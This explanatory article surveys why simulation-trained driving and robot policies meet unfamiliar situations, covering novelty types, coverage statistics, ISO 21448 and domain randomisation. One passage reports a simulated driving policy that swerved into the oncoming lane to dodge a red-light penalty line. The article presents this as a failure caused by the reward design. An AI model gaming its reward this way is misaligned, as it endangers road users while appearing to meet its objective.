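# Why simulation cannot cover every new situation, and how a deployed model should recognise and handle the unfamiliar

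## What makes an observation new to a trained model?

Many AI systems learn to act in a simulator, a program that generates artificial situations, before acting in the real world. Developers train driverless cars and robots this way because learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than anyone could safely make there. Eventually, such a system meets a situation that its simulator never generated. Researchers study this problem under several loosely defined names, including out-of-distribution generalisation, novelty detection and open-world learning. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) complained in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that thousands of papers had still not produced a consistent definition of novelty.

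### How a policy learns in a simulator

Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes two models trained in simulation, with the aim of eventually driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The simulated world is built from a detailed map of the city, with 436 km of drivable lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 vehicles at random on a patch of the map 200 metres square, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles at the roadside and pedestrians who walk fixed paths. Ten times a second, the policy receives a list of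 numbers describing the position, size and speed of the 63 nearest objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road, the state of the traffic lights, and its own speed and next waypoint. It then picks a steering angle and an acceleration. It gains reward for reaching waypoints and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. One of the two models trained on 630 years of driving in little more than a week of computing.

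Those 630 years contain only what the simulator can represent. It models every road user as a box with a length, a width and a velocity, and it doesn't include smoke or people waving.

### The training distribution and its edges

The training distribution consists of the situations a system trained on, together with how often each occurred. It matters because the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average reward over exactly that distribution:

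$$\pi^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s_0)}[\mathcal{R}(s)]$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting situations, and $\mathcal{R}(s)$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ from situation $s$ onwards. An average weights each situation by its frequency, so a situation that never arises in training has no weight, and crashing in it would not lower the policy's score. The policy's behaviour there is a by-product of fitting it to other situations.

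A trained model may still act sensibly in a new situation, especially one that resembles an old one, but nothing in the training procedure ensures it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour on entirely unseen values. They think designers have to add something to get it, such as prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions or further learning during deployment.

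The support of a distribution or simulator is the set of situations it can produce, however rarely. The Tartu simulator picks the coefficient of friction between tyre and road at random between 0.7 and 1.3, so 0.75 lies inside its support and 0.2, as on ice, lies outside it.

Coverage is the share of situations met in deployment that training included or closely resembled. If a car meets 1,000 scenes in a week and 990 of them closely resemble its training, its coverage for that week is 99%. Coverage depends as much on where the model is used as on how it was trained. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policy to CARLA, another driving simulator with its own maps, it sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish. They suspect their training contained no such turns. A simulator with enormous support can also provide poor coverage if most of what it generates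 never happens on the road.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. A camera image of a smoke-filled street is OOD for a policy that trained on clear images. Some papers apply the term to whole datasets. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs from that of the training data. By that definition, a change in how often situations occur is enough. The Tartu simulator switches off all traffic lights in half of its episodes, so a city where the lights always work has a different distribution, even if no single junction in it is new. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) uses "out-of-support" for the stricter case, such as a robot having to grasp an object larger or smaller than any in its training.

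The last pair of terms, aleatoric and epistemic, describes two kinds of uncertainty in a model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, so more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether the coin will land heads or tails and whether the word means head or tail. They can look up the word, but they can't know the result of the toss in advance. A new event ought to raise epistemic uncertainty, which engineers can estimate from the disagreement within an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately on the same task.

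Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends partly on what the model can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. So uncertainty that seems irreducible when a car has only one camera may disappear when the car gets a radar.

### Five kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of new observation combines familiar parts in a new way. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that the policy has met separately but never together. This is harder than it looks because nothing in training showed that the two can vary independently.

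A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value beyond the trained range. This is easy to check when the input is two numbers, but not when it is a camera image made up of many thousands. For images, the trained range corresponds to the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that most new inputs with so many dimensions fall outside this hull. Taken literally, almost every new image is therefore "beyond the range", including those that a policy handles well. The phrase is informative only about quantities that matter to the task, such as brightness, speed or friction.

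An observation can also be new because it contains a new class of object, such as a garbage container when training contained only cars. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to unseen categories as harder than extrapolation along a numerical scale. This makes sense because a trend in friction may continue from 0.5 to 0.4, while no trend connects cars to garbage containers.

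The world can also look entirely familiar but respond differently to actions, as when a driver brakes on black ice. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. Sisask and colleagues encountered such a change in CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complex dynamics. Their policies made no meaningful progress there until the researchers randomised the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. Detecting the change requires comparing what an action did with what it used to do, because a single image of the road would not show it.

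The last kind of novelty is a new observation type, meaning a new kind of object, cue or sensor signal rather than a new instance of a familiar kind. A new class of object is one case, listed separately because so much research concentrates on it. The wider category also includes cues for which the policy has no learned response. For example, a person standing in the road may be familiar while the raised palm that means "stop" is not. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* that familiar classes can take part in new actions and interactions.

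An observation may be new because of the sensor. A different camera, or smoke in front of the old one, produces a different image of the same street. Wibowo and colleagues call this a shift in the observation mechanism, and none of the studies they selected for review had tested one. A method reported as "robust to distributional shift" may therefore not have been tested against this kind of shift.

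### Rare, new and dangerous

Whether an observation is new to a model depends on that model's training history, not on how often the thing observed occurs in the world. A garbage container is common in any city, but it is new to a policy trained in a simulator that has none. Danger is separate from both novelty and rarity, and the experiments include cases that are only new, only rare or only dangerous.

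*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same driving model behind a car that slows down and stops. The version trained by imitation held its speed and hit the stopped car. Its training underrepresented the moments before such a stop, so the situation was rare and dangerous but not new. The other version was trained by self-play, in which the policy being trained also controls the simulated road users. It slowed down and steered around the stopped car, so more experience of a known kind was enough here.

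Novelty can be harmless, as in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues gave a near-optimal controller the wrong value for gravity or the pole's length, it balanced the pole as well as before. It failed only at extreme values of the pushing force, such as a push too weak to counter gravity.

A situation can also be dangerous without being rare or new. The Tartu policy had driven over stop lines throughout its training, but its map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and its reward included no penalty for failing to stop. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of its stop-sign violations in CARLA. In most of them, the policy had no other vehicle to give way to, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. They also inspected 110 red-light violations, and in about 16%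 of these the policy had swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the line that triggers the penalty. These failures come from the reward, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to detect them.

### New to whom?

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues define novelty as a relation between aspects of an environment and a particular agent, not a property of objects. Something is novel to an agent that has not experienced it and cannot derive a representation of it from what the agent already knows. Their example is a mass spectrometer, which is novel to a diabetes patient but routine for the doctor who uses it. Under the second condition, a three-wheeled van may not be novel to someone who has never come across one, because a person who knows about vans and wheels can work out most of what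 there is to know about it.

The same novelty can also have different consequences for different agents. It may be prohibitive, meaning that no plan succeeds unless the agent takes it into account, or obstructive, meaning that a particular action fails. It may also be beneficial, offering a shorter way to the goal, or merely a nuisance.

This definition suits a system that stores facts and rules and can check what follows from them. A neural network has no procedure for checking what it can "derive", so in practice researchers measure how much an input differs from past experience and set a threshold. Boult and colleagues base their 2020 framework on such measures, and they separate differences in the world from differences in what the agent observes, because the two need not agree. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent at first begins 70% of its runs on the left and 30% on the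 right, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later the proportions swap, but the camera is also mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. The agent cannot detect either change from the images alone until it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

Whether an observation is new depends on what the model was trained on. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), for example, placed stationary obstacles, including cars, a garbage container and a vending machine, in front of a simulated car in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*. They assumed that the car had learned to drive on streets without obstacles and, as a worst case, that it would keep driving along the road. The assumption about training is plausible. *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner that learned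 to follow its path and respect speed limits in obstacle-free simulation, and that its developers then tested in real driving.

Suppose a car's policy takes camera images as input and was trained on empty simulated streets in clear daylight. One evening the car meets a parked car at dusk, then a garbage container in its lane, and finally an officer directing traffic by hand through the smoke of a nearby fire. The table compares this policy with two others. One also uses images, but its training included parked cars by day and empty streets at dusk. The other receives a list of boxes, as the Tartu policy does.

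| Encounter | Trained on empty daylight streets | Also trained on parked cars by day and empty streets at dusk | Receives a list of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car at dusk | New class of object, in light beyond the trained range | New combination of known parts | A stationary box, as in training |
| Garbage container in the lane | New class of object | New class of object | A stationary box, perhaps in an odd place |
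| Officer signalling through smoke | New cue, in a degraded image | New cue, in a degraded image | A small box; the gesture is not in the input |

The last column rests on the large assumption that the software which turns sensor data into boxes still works at dusk and in smoke. If it does, a simpler input can make a new situation look familiar to the policy. *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares policies trained with and without obstacle vehicles on 10,000 randomly generated tasks that included other vehicles. Those trained without obstacles did about as well, and in one of the two driving tasks slightly better. Their training had used only a polygon that marks the drivable area, and they probably did well because an obstacle appeared to them as a narrower piece of road. But such an input also omits the officer's gesture, so neither the policy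 nor any check on its inputs can respond to the signal.

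## Why can a simulator not list every situation in advance?

The Tartu policy could train for another 630 years without encountering an officer's raised palm, because its simulator does not model hands. The developers could add hands, smoke, ice and garbage containers, but there would probably always be something else to add. A simulator can produce only what its parameters and object library can express, and even these combine into more scenes than any computer could run. Designers leave out what they do not think of, and the world changes after training. There may also be so many kinds of rare event that finding them one at a time hardly reduces the total. This argument supports the conclusion that some risk remains after any amount of simulated training, but not that simulation is useless. Each of its premises also faces a serious objection.

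### What a simulator can express

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk for a NASA workshop, Carnegie Mellon University engineer Koopman (2018) compared several ways of testing a driverless car. He noted that simulation is cheaper than driving on public roads and much easier to scale up, but "only tests things you have thought of". He made the same criticism of closed test tracks.

To generate useful scenes often enough for a policy to learn from them, a simulator has to favour some scenes over others, even if it randomises its settings or learns them from recordings. This leaves some situations too rare in the simulated data for the policy to learn. A simulator could in principle include every situation, since a program that sets each pixel of a camera image at random could produce any possible image, but in practice such a program would produce nothing but visual noise.

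Koopman's phrase is also a little too strong because a simulator can combine conditions at random and produce situations its designers never considered. Someone who has thought of rain, cyclists and roadworks may never have thought about all three together. Engineers use random combinations to look for dangers they did not foresee. ISO 34502, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, includes an annex on finding unknown critical scenarios by constrained random testing (ISO, 2022). However, the simulator can only combine things that its designers put into it.

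### Counting the combinations

Suppose a designer describes a street scene by 20 factors, such as the weather, the time of day and the road surface, and allows five values for each. The number of possible scenes is

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

A computer that ran 1,000 scenes a second would need about 3,000 years to run every combination of 20 factors with five possible values each. Adding another such factor would increase this to about 15,000 years. Real streets have far more than 20 relevant factors, and the order of events also affects what happens.

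Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022) give a general version in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. If all we know about a function of $d$ variables is a limit on how fast it can change, estimating it everywhere to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations. With 20 variables and an error of 0.1, that is $10^{20}$ evaluations.

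These numbers are weaker evidence against simulation than they seem. Go also has far more positions than any program could visit, yet programs trained by reinforcement learning play it better than any human. They can because positions have much in common, so a network that has learned from some of them can play well in others. Liu and Feng themselves regard deep learning as a way around the curse of dimensionality. The important difference between Go and driving is that Go's rules are few and fixed, so an exact simulator can produce any position that could arise in a match. Nobody has an exact simulator for a street, and this would still be true if streets had fewer combinations than Go.

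Testing can also be much cheaper than the count suggests. If a failure depends on only two factors, such as rain together with a worn lane marking, then a tester has to try every pair of values but not every complete scene. Each scene contains 190 pairs at once. For the 20 factors above, 50 scenes are enough to cover all pairs, and the method is simple:

1. Start from a standard table with 25 rows and six columns, in which any two columns show all 25 combinations of five values.
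2. Sort the 20 factors into four groups of five, and give each group its own column. In the first 25 scenes, all the factors in a group take the value in that group's column. Any two factors from different groups now meet in every combination.
3. For the next 25 scenes, give the five factors within each group five different columns. Any two factors from the same group now meet in every combination too.

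This is a strong objection to the idea that testers face 3,000 years of work, but it has limits. Fifty scenes can include at most 50 of the 125 combinations of values for any three factors, so they may miss a failure that happens only with a cyclist in dark clothing on a wet road at night. Fewer than 1,500 scenes can cover every combination of three, but no such list covers a factor that the tester left out, or a value between or beyond the five chosen. Pairwise testing is also meant for finding faults in a policy, and training one to drive may take many more than 50 scenes.

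### Omissions and a changing world

Designers leave situations out for ordinary reasons. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls that his team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites, where people wear such clothes. Koopman has also seen a stop sign at a naval air station that tells drivers to give way to fighter jets crossing the road.

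Other omissions come from local habits. Koopman lists the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, students who run across a busy road from their buses just before lectures start, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. A designer who lives in another city could easily miss all of these. Even a list that was complete at training time would become outdated as cities change their road layouts and people adopt new vehicles.

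Many changes are slow enough for developers to keep up by updating the simulator, but an update comes after someone has noticed the change, and often after a car has already encountered it. Cars can also meet situations missing from the simulator when they expand to new places, even if nothing in the world has changed. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis, by then in 15 US cities, keep encountering unexpected situations they have no script for.

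### Heavy tails and rare events

Developers may not be able to find every kind of surprise by driving, though they could if there were only a few hundred. Koopman shows why with two examples. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix what they find.

In the first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times, so with luck they fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The developers again see about 1,000 surprises, but almost all are of different kinds, and 99% of the kinds have not appeared yet. After about 1,000 successful repairs, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. The developers would have to drive about 69 billion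 miles to halve the original rate this way.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its rare kinds are so numerous that together they account for a large share of events. In Koopman's examples all kinds are equally common, but a mixture of common and rare kinds can behave in a similar way. Suppose the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common one, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. After $n$ events, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing that chance to a tenth takes a hundred times as many events.

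It is less clear that real roads are like this. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on a slide, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote only that such a distribution "could" prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Traffic data provides some evidence. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a single type of curve with a slowly thinning tail to recordings of human and automated driving from several continents. The curve matches both common behaviour and rare dangerous behaviour, and simulations based on it produce crash rates consistent with real ones. But this tail describes extreme behaviour in ordinary traffic, which a simulator can reproduce once someone has measured it. It doesn't show how many kinds of surprise no simulator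 includes.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the published version of their earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events, which makes them hard to learn from even when they are in the data. They think the shape of the distribution's tail is not essential.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the learning algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes how changing each of the network's parameters would change its score. If one scene in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 scenes contains a dangerous one only about once in 1,000 batches. In the other 999, the computed changes reflect nothing but ordinary driving and chance. Liu and Feng compare this with a calculation that sets the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero. Let $p_B$ be the share of dangerous scenes, and let $r = -\log_{10} p_B$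 be what they call rarity. They prove that

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all scenes}} \ge 10^{r} \cdot \sigma^2_{\text{dangerous scenes only}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the computed change. For one scene in a million, $r$ is 6, so the usual calculation has at least a million times the variance. The authors describe this as exponential growth with rarity, which sounds worse than it is. Because rarity is a logarithm, the factor simply grows in proportion to how seldom the events occur. The proof also assumes that ordinary scenes contribute nothing on average, and that the typical size of a scene's contribution does not depend on whether it is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training.

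Koopman describes surprises that are missing from the data, while Liu and Feng describe dangerous events that may be present but outnumbered. A simulator is a good remedy for the second problem because it can generate as many dangerous scenes as its designers want, provided they know which scenes to ask for. Liu and Feng point out in the preprint that crashes alone are not enough, because a policy also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

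### Does a policy need the full list?

Nobody gives learner drivers a list of every situation they will meet. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and they suggest that models that generalise and reason better might also manage without extensive driving data. A policy can handle situations that were never in the simulator if it learns the right rule from other situations and applies it correctly.

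Trained policies work because they generalise, so an unlisted situation does not automatically lead to failure. But generalisation is less likely to help when similar situations call for different actions, and Koopman describes such a case. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Both scenes contain the same sign, the same kind of pole and a person with a hand on it, so a policy trained only on fixed signs could reasonably generalise from them and drive into the construction site.

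Another objection is that many different events call for the same action. Maguire and colleagues observe that some emergencies require maximum braking because the car cannot swerve around the obstacle. A car that brakes for any large solid object in its lane needs no separate training for sofas, cows and garbage containers. There are far fewer than $5^{20}$ situations on a road if we count all those that require the same response as one.

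Grouping events by response helps a great deal with obstacles, provided that the car detects them. A good rule about braking for people would not have made up for the perception system's difficulty with yellow clothing. Grouping also requires knowing which events belong together, and the exceptions can be as unfamiliar as the events themselves. For example, stopping is the right response to most people standing in the road, but not to a police officer waving the car through.

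Testing in a simulator alone therefore cannot show that a policy will handle situations the simulator left out. This is the sound part of the coverage argument. It describes a risk and does not imply that failure is likely on any given day. Koopman takes a similar view. He writes that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all, and that the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable.

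A simulator that covers 99% of what a car meets is still useful, and for dangers that developers can describe, it may be the only practical way to measure the risk. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* describes a framework that estimates the probability of an accident for a complete driving system. The framework uses importance sampling, which generates rare events more often than they really occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus in one scene in a million. The simulator can show this in one scene in ten and count each resulting crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. The estimate then needs far fewer scenes than plain sampling would.

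The estimated risk depends on the traffic distribution the researchers assumed. An event with zero probability in that distribution adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on real roads. Liu and Feng write that importance sampling can also become very inefficient in complex scenes, which is why many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

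Although developers cannot list the events that their system has not met, they can estimate how often such events will turn up. Suppose that they log 10,000 unusual events, sort them into types, and find that 120 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type:

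$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of events and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Of the 10,000 logged events, 120 have a type that appears nowhere else in the log, so 1.2% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If the next event comes from the same source as the logged ones, it has about the same chance of being new.

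The reasoning can be made exact. If type $k$ has probability $p_k$, and events are independent, the expected number of types seen once, divided by $N$, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an event is of a type that did not occur among $N-1$ earlier events. The formula holds however many types there are and however heavy the tail is.

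Developers can use this estimate to find out which of Koopman's two examples is closer to their own situation. Both examples produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so the estimate is 99%. The developers would have to count every encounter with a surprise, including those that the car handles well after a repair. If they counted only failures, a successful repair would keep a kind from being counted twice, and every surprise would look new.

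The 1.2% is a share of events and doesn't measure harm. A new type of event may be furniture in the road or just a person in an unusual hat. The estimate also relies on only 120 types of event that were seen once, so chance alone could move it by a few tenths of a percentage point.

### The rule of three

When an event has not happened even once, as with fatal crashes in a small fleet, statisticians use another calculation. Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. The highest value of $p$ that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, therefore satisfies

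$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a car that completes 10,000 trips without a crash may still crash on up to about 3 trips in 10,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Turning the rule around gives the distance:

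$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

All of these miles would have to pass without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover them. A fleet of 3,000 cars driven the same way would need five months.

The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate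 safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale, and that developers also need other methods.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, reached a similar result for New York taxis. They estimated that the taxis had one fatal or serious crash per 134 million miles, and calculated that showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle matches this rate would take 401 million miles without such a crash.

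A simulator could cover these miles quickly. At 25 miles per hour, the Tartu model's 630 years of training come to about 138 million miles, so the same computer could cover 275 million in about two weeks. But a clean record in simulation puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in simulation. That limit would apply to the road only if the simulator contained everything that makes cars fail there, in realistic proportions, and the coverage argument gives reasons to doubt that.

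### When the estimates fail

Both the Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three assume that the future resembles the past. On a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) described the RAND calculation as ordinary statistical inference that assumes the system and its use do not change. He defended its conclusion for people whose only evidence of safety is the driving record. Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) pointed out that two pairs of aerospace researchers had published forerunners of the argument decades earlier.

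In the same discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) listed ways the assumption can fail. Any software update or change in where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience. If developers updated the software weekly and counted each version separately, they would need about 65,000 cars driving around the clock to reach 275 million miles before the next update. Counting each version separately is probably too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but nobody has a simple rule for how much of the old record still counts. The human death rate also varies a great deal with the drivers and conditions in the comparison.

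A change of place affects the Good–Turing estimate in a similar way. Ten thousand events logged in a desert city in summer may justify the 1.2% estimate for that city and season, but they are poor evidence about a northern city in winter, where snow alone could produce dozens of new event types in a day. The formula also treats events as independent, but they may come in clusters. For example, one street festival can fill a log with strange encounters with a single cause.

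The estimate also depends on how the developers categorise events. If they log every animal on the road as "animal", they will soon stop finding new types. If they record the species, they may log an emu, an alpaca and a tortoise once each, and the estimate rises even though the traffic is the same. Useful categories separate events that require different responses, but the developers may not know which events those are until the car has responded badly. The car can also log only what it detects. If it mistakes a person in yellow for a road sign, it logs a road sign, and the calculation includes neither the encounter with the person nor the error.

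### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an international standard that deals with hazards that developers have not identified. The 2022 edition is still current. Its replacement was at an early stage in July 2026, when ISO registered the start of a study of a working draft.

ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but are dangerous because of limits in the design, which ISO calls functional insufficiencies. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Some functional insufficiencies are limits of performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. Others are gaps in the specification. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it. Developers may be unaware of either kind. A triggering condition is whatever in a situation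 activates the insufficiency, such as a road sign that the automatic braking system misidentifies as a car ahead.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where and when the system may operate. ISO's 2021 draft labels the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". Because these are unknown, developers cannot test for them one by one, so they search for them, for instance with long test drives. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can work on.

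No search can show that Area 3 is empty, and ISO does not require developers to show this. They must instead evaluate the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion they set beforehand, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. They also set a validation target, which is the evidence they will use to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The rule of three is one way to derive the target from the criterion. If the criterion is one accident per million kilometres, three million kilometres without an accident would support it at 95% confidence, under the assumptions already described.

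Those assumptions can fail after release. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, when customers are already using the system, that covers monitoring in the field and a process for resolving any problems found. This is sensible because the world changes, but customers and other road users will still be present when some of the unknown scenarios first occur.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that existing definitions of safety need more fundamental revision. They say that the terminology of industry standards emphasises specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from cars with human drivers, who could deal with much of what the designers had not foreseen. ISO 21448 partly addresses this criticism by treating unknown scenarios separately, but it leaves open how much risk from them is acceptable. ISO defines unreasonable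 risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which cannot be calculated from test miles.

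## How far can randomised and generated simulations extend coverage?

Developers can extend a simulator's coverage without writing every situation by hand. They can randomise its settings, search it for dangerous cases, let simulated road users create situations for one another, or use a simulator trained on video. Learned simulators extend coverage furthest because they can generate things nobody programmed, such as an elephant on the road. But they don't remove the problem of situations nobody listed, and they make it harder to tell whether a simulated event is realistic.

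### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's appearance or physics so widely that the real world may look to the trained model like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used simulated images to train neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. For each simulated image, their program changed the texture of every surface and the lighting, moved the camera slightly, and added up to ten other objects as clutter. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism.

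The networks' estimates were off by an average of about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The researchers then removed parts of the randomisation one at a time. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Leaving out the clutter raised the error on real, cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so varied textures had not prepared the network for clutter when its training included none. The training clutter did not have to look like real objects, however. After training with geometric blocks as clutter, another network located a can of Spam among food packages it had never encountered, and the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials. Randomisation worked well for new instances of clutter here, but the designers had to include some form of clutter in the simulation.

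Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of work. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated it for a robot hand at OpenAI:

1. Start with one simulated environment, using physical settings measured on the real robot.
2. Pick a setting, such as friction, and fix it at one edge of its current range. Draw the other settings at random from their own ranges.
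3. Test the policy there several times. If it does well on average, widen the range at that edge. If it does badly, narrow it.
4. Keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s², while the real value is about 9.8.

The team first compared policies on the simpler task of turning a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges did about equally well in simulation, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 targets. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 targets and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3.

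For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy had to carry them out. The best policy had about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In two of ten trials, it completed a sequence as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube, and in six it completed at least half of the sequence. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the full sequence.

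The hand also kept working when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a plush giraffe. None of this had been in the simulator. The researchers did not measure how much these disturbances hurt performance, but they investigated how the policy adapts. It has a memory, and they suspected that varied training had taught it to work out the physics of its current environment. To test this, they disabled a random joint partway through simulated trials. Failures jumped and then declined, although the policy never did as well as with an intact hand.

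This is a good argument that randomisation can train a policy to adapt, as well as widen the range of situations a simulator covers. A policy that adapts does not need to have trained in exactly the world it meets. But it adapts by observing the results of its own actions, which works for a stiff joint or a slippery road but not for an officer's raised palm, because a car cannot learn what the gesture means by testing its brakes.

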